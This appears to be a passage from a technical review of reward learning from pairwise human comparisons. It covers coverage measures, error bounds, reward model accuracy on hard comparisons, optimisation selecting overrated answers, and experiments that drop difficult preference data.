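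Mixing easy and hard comparisons can even reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B and A to C only 60% of the time, because those differences are hard to notice, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time. Although the majority prefers the better option in every pair, a Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of each comparison puts B ahead of A by about 0.12, because B's clear win over C counts for more than A's two narrow wins.

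The fit fails here because no set of scores matches all three results. The gap between A and C should be 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but the gap measured from the choices is only 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena, using about 15,000 votes for a winner on 74 pairs of models. The inconsistencies accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the measured gaps, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with chance variation alone (p = 0.008). This is weak evidence that uneven attention distorts rewards in practice, because the effect was small and Xing notes that combining votes from different people on different requests could also produce it.

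### Measuring what the comparisons cover

With only one unknown weight, it is easy to see which questions are missing. A reward with hundreds of features needs a more general measure. Let x be the difference in features between the two options of a comparison, such as (1, −k) in the example. The covariance of the feature differences is the average

Σ = average of x xᵀ

over all collected comparisons. For two features, it contains the average squared difference in each and the average product of the two differences.

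Suppose a later decision depends on a feature difference v. Then vᵀΣv is the average squared amount by which the collected comparisons varied along v. Coverage is good if this quantity is reasonably large for every v that later decisions will involve.

Suppose a dataset has two kinds of comparison. In agreement pairs, one answer is both safer and more helpful by 1, so x is (1, 1). In conflict pairs, one answer is safer by 1 and the other is more helpful by 1, so x is (1, −1). Agreement pairs are easy, but their reward gap is w + (1 − w) = 1 for every w, so they provide no information about the trade-off. If a share s of the comparisons are conflict pairs, coverage is 4s along the trade-off and 4(1 − s) along the direction in which safety and helpfulness rise together. With 1% conflict pairs, these figures are 0.04 and 3.96.

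Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the resulting error. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with true weights θ and maximum-likelihood estimates θ̂. If the comparisons cover every direction at least a little, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)) ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

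where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The left side is the typical error in the estimated reward gap on the comparisons that the developer collected. It shrinks as the dataset grows, but says little about a comparison unlike the collected ones. For a new feature difference v, the error in the gap can be as large as the right side multiplied by

√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

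This factor is 1/√(1 − s) for an agreement pair and 1/√s for a conflict pair. With 1% conflict pairs, it is about 1 for an agreement pair and 10 for a conflict pair. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of n, 10,000 comparisons with this mix give about the same guarantee on the trade-off as 100 conflict pairs would. The guarantee depends on the number of conflict pairs, s × n, so with none the bound gives no guarantee on the trade-off. Ordinary test accuracy could easily fail to reveal this problem, because a reward model that got every conflict pair wrong could still score 99% on a test set with the same mix as the training data.

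### When good coverage is still not enough

Comparisons can provide good coverage without conflict pairs. Suppose half the comparisons vary only in safety and half vary only in helpfulness. No one weighs safety against helpfulness, but the feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) together cover every direction, including the trade-off between the two.

If users never made mistakes, these comparisons would show only that both weights are positive. With Bradley–Terry mistakes at a sharpness of 10, users would choose the less safe answer 1.1% of the time and the less helpful one 0.4% of the time. The learner could infer the trade-off from the difference between these rates, but it would need about 130 times as many answers as with conflict pairs. Its estimate would also depend on these rare mistakes having the cause the model assumes. If users also misclicked 1% of the time, the error rates would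 be 2.1% and 1.4%, and the learner would estimate the reward gap at k = 1 as 0.04 instead of 0.10.

The constant γ in the error bound partly reflects this problem. It equals p(1 − p) at the largest reward gap the assumptions allow, so γ is 0.20 for a gap of 1 and 0.0066 for a gap of 5. Because the bound is proportional to 1/γ, it is about 30 times looser in the second case. But γ is a worst-case figure for the whole dataset, and Σ gives a lopsided comparison as much weight as a close one. The coverage figure can therefore be high even when almost every answer was predictable.

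Fisher information accounts for both coverage and predictability. Shen and colleagues study several selection rules, including one that scores a set of comparisons by the determinant of its Fisher information matrix, which is zero if the set leaves any direction uncovered. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar tension between margin (how clearly one answer beats the other) and connectivity (how well comparisons link different answers). It recommends concentrating data on the comparisons that matter where the reward model will be used.

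Zhu and colleagues note that their bound also suggests a rule for active learning, that the learner should ask about the pair whose feature difference the data cover worst. In the dataset with 1% conflict pairs, that would be a conflict pair. But like most selection rules, this one does not depend on whether people can judge the pair.

### A measured case

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how well reward models learn a trade-off that appears in few comparisons. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label each pair of answers. They then trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on sets of pairs that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated.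 The training data included the texts and labels but not the scores.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy where the two scores tended to conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy on similar pairs fell by less than 2 points, while the models' advantage over guessing on conflicting pairs fell by almost half, from 14.5 to 7.8 points. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so this problem can also arise in training sets that weren't designed to produce it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that unlimited data would have revealed the trade-off, since each training set contained some conflicts. Because a formula supplied every label, the experiment measures the effect of coverage separately from that of human difficulty.

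In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar removed one kind of comparison entirely. In the HH-RLHF data, annotators judged answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness and answers to requests designed to provoke harmful answers for harmlessness. The experiment used a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests. When training included none of these combinations, all three model designs they tried scored just under 55% on them, and accuracy improved as they added more. A design with a separate output for each objective did better than the simplest one, and discouraging the model from encoding the type of request helped further, but neither change made up for having no such examples.

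### What a better fit can and cannot do

A pessimistic learner lowers its reward estimates for options that the data cover poorly, so it can avoid choosing them on weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which choosing the option with the highest maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset. The pessimistic learner's loss shrinks towards zero as the data grow, but this guarantee requires the data to cover the best behaviour well. The standard procedure for language models does not account for uncertainty about the reward, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a major caveat.

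No method of fitting can fully make up for missing coverage. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) measure coverage by comparing how much the features of answers vary under the ideal model that training aims for and under the model that generated the data. Their coverage number, C, is the largest ratio of the first variance to the second in any direction, so a higher number means worse coverage. They prove that, in the worst case, the error of any learner limited to the original model's answers shrinks no faster than √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons. If the ideal model's answers vary 100 times as much along the trade-off between safety and helpfulness as the answers that people compared, the learner may need 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision. Collecting new comparisons from the updated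 model can improve coverage during training, but only if people can judge the answers it produces.

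## How reward models score hard comparisons, and what optimisation does with their errors

Reward models tend to be least accurate on the comparisons people find hardest. Gaps in the training data could cause this, but so could unreliable human answers in the test data. The errors do more harm in use than in testing, because developers use reward models to search for high-scoring answers, and the search tends to find answers the reward model overrates.

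### Accuracy by difficulty

In 2023, Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for safety and one for helpfulness. It tested them on new comparisons in which annotators had rated how much better the chosen answer was. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Annotators' grade | Safety model on safety comparisons | Helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
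| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

Meta argued that accuracy on the most distinct pairs matters most for improving the chatbot. Its training method also favoured those pairs by requiring a larger reward gap when annotators had graded the chosen answer as clearly better. Putting less emphasis on the other pairs is reasonable when the two answers are nearly equal in quality, because a mistake does little harm, but a mistake may do much more harm when the annotator was unsure.

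Human disagreement limits any reward model's accuracy, so low accuracy in the lowest grade doesn't prove that the reward is underdetermined there. If 55% of annotators would choose answer A, a reward model that always picks A matches a randomly chosen annotator only 55% of the time. Meta's annotators agreed less often on similar pairs, so its reward models may have been close to this limit.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of this limit. If a share p of annotators would choose the more popular answer, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible accuracy is p. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. If every comparison is equally hard, p is about 75%, and no reward model could be more accurate than that. If instead 26% of comparisons have an obvious winner and annotators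 choose at random on the rest, agreement is still 63%, but the best possible accuracy drops to 63%.

A recent paper, *Diffusion Reward Models*, also measures accuracy by difficulty. Its reward model produces many possible scores for each answer, so it can identify uncertain comparisons, where the two answers' scores overlap. On helpfulness comparisons from the public benchmark RMB, accuracy was 80.8% overall and 88.1% after Wang and colleagues dropped the most uncertain 30%. So accuracy on the dropped comparisons must have been about 64%. The result can't show whether the reward model lacked evidence about those comparisons or their labels were unreliable.

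### Tests with a clear right answer

Disagreement between people matters less when one answer is correct and the other is not. RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs of this kind in chat, code, mathematics and safety. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each pair starts with a better and a worse answer. A language model rewrites each answer in two plainer styles, so every answer has a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons, which are sorted by difficulty according to how the two answers differ in style. The hardest are those in which the worse answer looks more elaborate, though a person who reads for content may find them easy.

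Recent reward models do well on this test. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, and 91.5% for its own system, which uses a 27-billion-parameter language model. These are averages over all difficulty levels. They show that a reward model can largely learn to ignore superficial style, but not that it can resolve comparisons people are unsure about.

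Scores are much lower when the right style depends on the request. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to the same question, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. The models then wrote a request for each answer, meant to suit only that answer. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery matches a short, formal answer, while a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop matches a long, casual one.

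The best of 24 reward models picked the suitable answer in 70.0% of pairs. The best accuracy when choosing among all four answers was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. When a request was worded in three different ways, the reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy ranked the four answers in the same order only 58% of the time.

Differences in taste can't easily explain these errors, because each request makes clear what the user wants. The errors involve the same features of style that cause many of the disagreements that data filters remove, so missing comparisons may be part of the cause. But Zhou and Li did not vary the training data. AI models wrote the requests and answers, and people checked only a random fifth of the items.

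Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for comparisons on which reward models contradict one another. Ten reward models scored answers to 1,000 prompts. For each of the 45 pairs of models, the researchers selected the ten comparisons on which the two models' reward gaps differed most. Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model, then picked the better answer in each comparison, with no ties allowed.

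The next table gives results for three reward models that appear in all three tests.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | *RMGAP*, pairs | Agreement with the judge on disputed comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 68.0% | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 67.3% | 49.9% |

The judge agreed with the first model in only 24.9% of its disputes with the others, but this doesn't mean that the model usually picks the worse answer. When two reward models favour opposite answers, the judge can agree with only one of them, and the average across all ten models was 50%. These three models rank in opposite orders on RM-Bench and on disputed comparisons, while their scores on *RMGAP* are close. A high score on one set of comparisons is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model will behave on another. Luo and colleagues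 used an AI judge, so the disputed comparisons can't show which model people would agree with.

### When equally accurate reward models disagree

Average scores can also hide disagreement between annotators. Jha ranked six chatbots by the experts' answers in MultiPref and again by the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical, even though the groups often disagreed about individual comparisons.

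A more direct test for underdetermination is to train several reward models on the same comparisons, check that they are equally accurate on easy ones, and see whether they diverge on hard ones. If the data determine the reward, randomness in training should have little effect on it.

Eisenstein and colleagues came close to this test. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but often picked different outputs as the best of 16. When one reward model chose the best of several outputs, reward models built on a different pretraining run scored its choice much lower than those built on the same run. Larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, showed the same gap.

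Reward models can diverge even when they share the same pretrained model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads trained on the same data on top of a small, frozen language model. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about 2 points. The gaps between two answers' scores also varied substantially across heads, so the heads did not differ merely by a constant. This happened in all four groups of test items (ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning), so it does not show that divergence is specific to hard comparisons.

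Neither study sorted its test items by how confidently people could answer them. Even if one had, near-ties could have made the result misleading. Suppose two reward models estimate the reward gap between two answers, each with an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the true gap is 2, they almost never disagree about the better answer. When it is 0.1, they disagree 49% of the time, although their estimates are just as precise. A good test would measure how much the estimated gaps vary between models, as well as how often the models prefer different answers. It would also need comparisons that are hard for other reasons, such as conflicting values or a hidden error.

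### How the pretrained model fills the gap

If the comparisons don't determine some scores, those scores must depend on something else. Developers usually start training a reward model from an existing language model, and that model's leanings appear to carry over.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. Two of the models came from the same developer, who had trained them on the same comparisons, yet the Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom"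 highest and the Gemma-based one variations of "Love".

The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words before reward training. They also trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two shrank only during about the first third of training.

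Training on more comparisons brought the Llama and Gemma reward models close together, but only after roughly 100,000 or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. A different team trained another pair on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these also remained far apart, though that team used a method that preserves more of the original language model.

People could reasonably disagree about whether love or freedom is greater, so this is good evidence that pretraining influences scores on at least one kind of hard comparison. It is weaker evidence about selection bias, because Christian and colleagues varied the number and source of the comparisons, but not their difficulty. The improvement with more data also suggests that ordinary datasets contain some evidence about these values, even if not much.

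### Scores where annotators split or tie

A reward model that could detect disagreement would give the two answers similar scores when annotators are evenly divided. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this by training them on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and scoring 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. They also tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a larger public reward model, on MultiPref.

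The table gives the average probability that each reward model assigned to whichever answer it scored higher, so no figure can fall below 50%. The first column of results covers comparisons where no annotator rejected the answer that most chose. The second covers comparisons that most annotators called a tie.

| Reward model and training labels | Annotators agreed on a winner | Annotators agreed on a tie |
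|---|---|---|
| Skywork, on MultiPref | 84% | 76% |
| MultiPref, one combined label per comparison | 79% | 66% |
| MultiPref, every annotator's label | 67% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2, one combined label per comparison | 75% | 67% |
| HelpSteer2, every annotator's label | 72% | 63% |

The reward models were only slightly less confident about ties. Skywork's average confidence of 76% is what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward gap of more than 1. Some confidence is unavoidable on this measure, because random errors in the scores always put one answer ahead. Training on every annotator's label brought confidence on ties closer to 50%, but it also reduced confidence in the answers that annotators agreed on.

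Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored disputed comparisons much like agreed ones. For example, they trained a reward model on annotators' combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.22 when their preferences diverged. When at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, or 85% of the gap for agreed winners. A language model trained on these scores would learn one group's preference almost as strongly as one that everyone shared.

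The researchers had deliberately restored HelpSteer2's disputed items, so missing comparisons are not the main explanation here. Combining several opinions into one label hides some of the disagreement, but even training on every label did not make the scores for disputed comparisons clearly different from those for other comparisons. Keeping hard comparisons in the data is therefore not enough to make an ordinary reward model's scores reflect people's disagreement about them.

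### How optimisation selects overrated answers

When a developer uses a reward model to choose among many answers, the highest score often goes to an answer that the reward model overrates. Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers. The training data cover 90 of them well, and the reward model scores these with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.2. The data cover the other ten poorly, and the error in their scores has a standard deviation of 1.0. All the errors are independent and have a mean of zero.

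The highest score among the 90 answers will be about 0.5 too high on average, and the highest among the ten about 1.5 too high. The overall winner comes from the ten about 97% of the time. The reward model has no general bias towards the ten and underrates about half of them, but choosing the highest score favours the answers it overrates.

This does no harm if the answers are equally good. If the ten poorly covered answers are worse by 1, one of them still wins about half the time. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, a poorly covered answer wins about 99% of the time. A wider search gives large errors more chances to occur, so it can make the chosen answer worse.

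Evidence from real reward models is more mixed. Wang and colleagues had their diffusion reward model choose among candidate answers on five tasks with checkable answers. Its average score across the tasks rose from 51.2% with two candidates to 57.4% with 16 and 57.6% with 32. Some other reward models levelled off or got worse as the number of candidates grew. Penalising uncertainty, by ranking answers by their average reward minus 0.4 standard deviations, added less than 0.2 points. Large random errors therefore seem to explain only a small part of this reward model's mistakes.

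Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes the language model instead of picking from a fixed set of answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the reward models' rankings of the language model's summaries diverged as training progressed, especially when this penalty was weak. In some runs, the objective being optimised kept improving while scores from a larger reward model fell.

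Combining several reward models helped, because an answer overrated by one might get a lower score from the others. When reward models picked a summary from a set of candidates, their choice beat the starting model's summary 90% of the time using the average score of five models with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% using five that shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% using a single model. The larger reward model that judged these results was trained on the same comparisons, so it may have made some of the same errors. In reinforcement learning, an AI judge that had not been trained on those comparisons detected more deterioration.

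Combining reward models can't correct an error that all of them share. In the helpful-assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training with a combination of five reward models, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the summaries annotators preferred had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Shared errors also limit the test for underdetermination, because reward models can agree about answers far from the training data for reasons unrelated to human preferences.

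### Fresh comparisons from the current model

To correct these errors, developers collect new comparisons between answers from the latest version of the language model. If the reward model has overrated some answers, people will prefer others, and refitting the reward model can lower the overrated answers' scores. In the example with 100 answers, suppose new comparisons reduce the error for the ten poorly covered answers from 1.0 to 0.2. One of those ten would then win about 10% of the time, in line with their share of the answers.

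For Llama 2, Meta collected annotations in weekly batches. Before each further round of training, it gathered comparisons of the newest model's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on.

Kim and colleagues prove that collecting fresh comparisons during training can reduce the total number a learner needs. In their version of direct preference optimisation, the current language model writes each batch of answers, annotators compare them, and the learner updates the model. The first batch has to be large enough to move the model closer to the ideal one. The improved model's answers then cover the relevant differences better, so the next batch is more informative. Under the proof's assumptions, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches the limit set by the batch size.

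Let C be their coverage number, on which higher values mean worse coverage, and let ε be the permitted error in the model's parameters. R limits how far the ideal model's parameters can be from the starting model's. Leaving out constants, slowly growing factors and the effect of the number of features, the comparisons needed are

fixed data from the starting model: C / ε²

fresh data each round: the larger of R² / ε² and C × ln(R/ε)

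With C = 100, R = 3 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 900. Poor coverage still matters at the start, even with fresh data, because both approaches need at least about C comparisons before they can learn reliably. But with fresh data, it no longer multiplies the number of comparisons needed to reach a given precision.

Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of answers designed to vary in every direction that matters. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C.

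Both proofs assume that every pair receives a label and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If annotators skip the new answers, coverage may improve for the language model's outputs but not for the labelled comparisons. Suppose the updated model writes long proofs, and pairs of its answers differ 100 times as often in whether they contain hidden errors. If annotators label only one in 100 of those pairs, a batch of the same size contains no more evidence about hidden errors than before.

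Skipping can also make the problem worse over several rounds. If the reward model overrates proofs that annotators can't follow, training makes such proofs more common, and annotators skip a larger share of each batch. The answers that most need correcting then get the fewest corrections. Forcing annotators to choose fills the gap in the data, but they may choose wrongly. As Kim and colleagues note, the learner converges to the preferences of whoever supplies the labels, even if they can't tell a valid proof from a persuasive one.

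## Experiments that train with the hard comparisons left out

The most direct way to find out what hard comparisons contribute is to train with and without them, as several teams have done. The strongest evidence that omitting them helps comes from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The team discarded the half of a dataset that was most difficult for its models, and the resulting language model won far more often in tests on general requests.

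### How the models ranked difficulty

Gao and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the language model itself supplies the scores. Its implicit reward for an answer is

reward = β × log(probability of the answer now / probability before training)

where β is a constant. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimises the usual penalty, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer has become twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the reward gap is β × ln 4, or about 1.39β.

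To rank the comparisons, the team split the dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half, and tested it on the other. They repeated this with three different splits, so each comparison had three losses from models not trained on it. The average of these is the comparison's validation loss, which is high when the models favour the rejected answer.

In 40 runs with four models and different samples of data, the models learned to get 300 test comparisons right in much the same order. For each model, that order correlated with validation loss at 0.92 to 0.93.

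A comparison therefore counts as difficult when models trained on other comparisons cannot predict its answer. The task may be beyond the model, the label may be wrong, or the comparison may reflect a preference that doesn't show up in the rest of the data. In the earlier example where 1% of comparisons pitted safety against helpfulness, models trained on the other 99% could easily get that 1% wrong. A filter based on validation loss might then remove the only direct evidence about the trade-off.

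Validation loss also does not measure how hard people find a comparison. One item of medium difficulty asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and anyone with a calculator could pick the right answer in seconds. People did not supply most of the judgments either. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that language models rated the answers in both datasets that Gao and colleagues used.

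### What happened without the difficult half

The datasets were UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 comparisons, and a smaller, cleaner set of about 7,000 from the company Argilla. The team trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model trained on all the comparisons in random order, on all of them from easy to difficult, or on only the easiest 50% to 60% in random order.

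The models then answered 805 general requests from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and ArmoRM, a public reward model, judged how often their answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's. On UltraFeedback, training on the difficult comparisons lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average across the four models. Models trained only on easy comparisons, in random order, did about as well as models trained from easy to difficult had done before they reached the difficult ones. The benefit therefore came mainly from leaving out the difficult comparisons, not from the order of training.

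Gao and colleagues turned this into a method, Selective DPO, which trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2's standard test, which uses a language model as judge, it raised Mistral's win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% and Llama's from 15.5% to 25.3%, which they report as gains of 9 to 16 percentage points. After a correction for answer length, the gains were 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama, and they acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer answers. They chose the 50% cutoff after seeing how models did on the same 805 requests, which probably inflates the result a little.

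### Wrong labels or limited ability

If most of the difficult comparisons had the wrong winner, leaving them out would be ordinary data cleaning. To test whether they did, the team reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of the Argilla comparisons. Performance still fell, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause.

This test only rules out a very high error rate. If 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong, and performance should suffer even though errors had been part of the problem. Reversing only the labels that ArmoRM judged to be mistaken is a stronger test, though it relies on ArmoRM to find the mistakes. Doing so raised Mistral's win rate by just 0.6 points and Llama's by 0.4.

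The comparisons around the difficulty level where performance starts to fall had correct labels but required skills such as arithmetic or translation from Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues considered two of the three most difficult comparisons mislabelled. In one of these, a user asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. The answer labelled as better adds a long travel description, while the other simply punctuates the phrase.

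The team's explanation is that difficult comparisons exceed a model's capacity. They trained Qwen models of three sizes on growing shares of the Argilla data, from easy to difficult, and fitted a curve to the results. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. If this trend continues, a much larger model would gain little from leaving out the difficult comparisons, and might do worse. However, three sizes from one model family are weak evidence for extrapolating that far.

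### What an average win rate can hide

A method can get worse on hard requests and still raise its average win rate. Suppose 5% of requests are hard, and a model's win rate falls from 12.5% to zero on those but rises from 12.5% to 30% on the rest. Its average rises to 28.5%. Using a reward model as the judge makes the problem worse, since reward models tend to be least accurate on the comparisons people find hardest.

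An appendix to the paper contains some evidence of such a loss in its results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with definite answers.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO on all comparisons | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9% | 44.4% | 43.7% |

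All four models did worse with the filter than without it. Mistral's accuracy halved even as its win rate on general requests more than doubled. Gao and colleagues give two reasons. The filter removes many mathematical comparisons, and the filtered Mistral model often gave the right number in a conversational style that the test does not accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back up to 28.6%. The format problem makes it impossible to tell how much mathematical ability Mistral lost, but anyone looking only at the win rate would have missed the drop in accuracy.

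### Later experiments disagree

Pang and colleagues tested Selective DPO again, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and got mixed results. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but its length-corrected win rate was 8.9%, slightly below ordinary DPO's 9.4%. On a version of the same model that already followed instructions well, ordinary DPO won 20.3% of the time and Selective DPO won 1.1%. A gap that large may be due as much to training settings as to the choice of comparisons.

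Their own experiments measure difficulty by the difference between the two answers' ratings, so the hard comparisons are closer to near-ties. When they trained Llama on 5,000 comparisons at a time, it did best with large differences and worst with small ones. But the small-difference comparisons became useful when the model instead learned to imitate the preferred answer. Pang and colleagues attribute the harm to an instability in DPO, which can make both answers less probable when they are very similar.

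This matters for reward models because a separate reward model does not write answers, so it cannot fail in that way. Gao and colleagues likewise say they validated their principle only for DPO. Imitation avoids the instability by ignoring the rejected answer, so the learner gets no information about the reward gap.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the most difficult 10% of each dataset, the comparisons with the smallest implicit reward gap, including those where the scoring model favoured the rejected answer. In seven of eight results, a language model trained with DPO on this tenth scored higher than one trained on the full dataset.

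They also trained ordinary reward models, which are more relevant here. The table shows their accuracy on two parts of the RewardBench test after training on all the data, a random 10%, or the most difficult 10%.

| Training data | Harder chat: all / random / difficult | Reasoning: all / random / difficult |
|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 60.4% / 51.6% / 63.4% | 56.2% / 55.9% / 55.3% |
| Skywork | 68.9% / 64.3% / 77.9% | 83.5% / 63.4% / 61.4% |
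| UltraFeedback | 60.3% / 59.8% / 64.3% | 70.6% / 68.9% / 69.0% |
| RLHFlow | 71.3% / 69.4% / 71.0% | 77.2% / 75.6% / 69.9% |

On harder chat, models trained on the difficult tenth of the data scored 2 to 14 points higher than models trained on a random tenth in all four datasets, and higher than models trained on the full data in three. On reasoning, they scored lower than models trained on the full data in all four, though much of that drop also appears with a random tenth and so comes from having less data. An overall score would hide the difference between these two results.

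The disagreement with Gao and colleagues is puzzling because the two methods rank comparisons by almost the same quantity. Validation loss rises steadily as the implicit reward gap falls, so sorting by one is equivalent to sorting by the other. The methods differ mainly in the scoring model. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on the other half of the same dataset, while Qi and colleagues used a Llama model already trained on other preference data. Whether difficult comparisons help may therefore depend on which model is used to measure difficulty.

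### Leaving out disputed comparisons

One experiment did use human disagreement to choose which comparisons to leave out. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes training chatbots for engaging social conversation. Three annotators judged each pair of answers, which came from real user traffic. The researchers trained separate reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on every annotation including the conflicting ones, and on one randomly chosen annotation per pair.

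| Training data | Accuracy on unanimous pairs | Accuracy on all pairs, one random label each |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 59.0% |
| Every annotation | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| One random annotation per pair | 71.0% | 60.2% |

Leaving the disputed pairs out of training barely changed accuracy on the unanimous pairs. The researchers conclude that single annotations are good enough for training, but caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement among annotators.

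The results show little about the disputed pairs, because the second test mixes them with unanimous ones. Single labels are also a poor way to judge a reward model on disputed pairs, because the annotators' disagreement limits how often any model can match them. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it does not measure the inflated reward gaps that a unanimity filter produces.

### Simulated teachers that skip or call a tie

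Robotics researchers can avoid unreliable labels by simulating the person who gives them. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, each with a known true reward. A simulated teacher compares short clips of the robot's behaviour, and the robot is scored on the true reward it finally earns.

The ideal teacher, called Oracle, always picks the clip with the higher true reward. The others each depart from it in one way:

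- Skip discards a comparison if *both* clips earn less than a threshold.
- Equal declares a tie if the clips' rewards differ by less than a threshold.
- Mistake picks the wrong clip 10% of the time.
- Stoc chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of each clip.

The threshold for Skip and Equal is 10% of the current robot's average earnings over a clip of that length. If the average is 25, the threshold is 2.5. Given clips worth 10 and 10.5, Skip picks the second, while Equal marks them as tied. Given clips worth 1 and 2.4, Skip discards the comparison, even though one clip is more than twice as good. As the robot improves, the threshold rises, and behaviour that was once acceptable falls below it.

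Lee and colleagues ran two learning algorithms ten times on each task. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle. The wrong answers from Mistake and Stoc often did serious damage. Recording less than a full set of strict preferences was therefore harmless or even helpful, as long as the recorded answers were right.

Skip leaves out pairs in which both behaviours are poor, much like a vote for "neither response is valid" in language-model data, although the paper's discussion describes it as leaving out similar behaviours. The result is therefore not evidence for discarding near-ties. Pairs of poor behaviours may matter little for a robot that has stopped behaving poorly by the end of training. Equal keeps every pair and trains on ties as 50/50 preferences, which is a simple way of taking ties into account.

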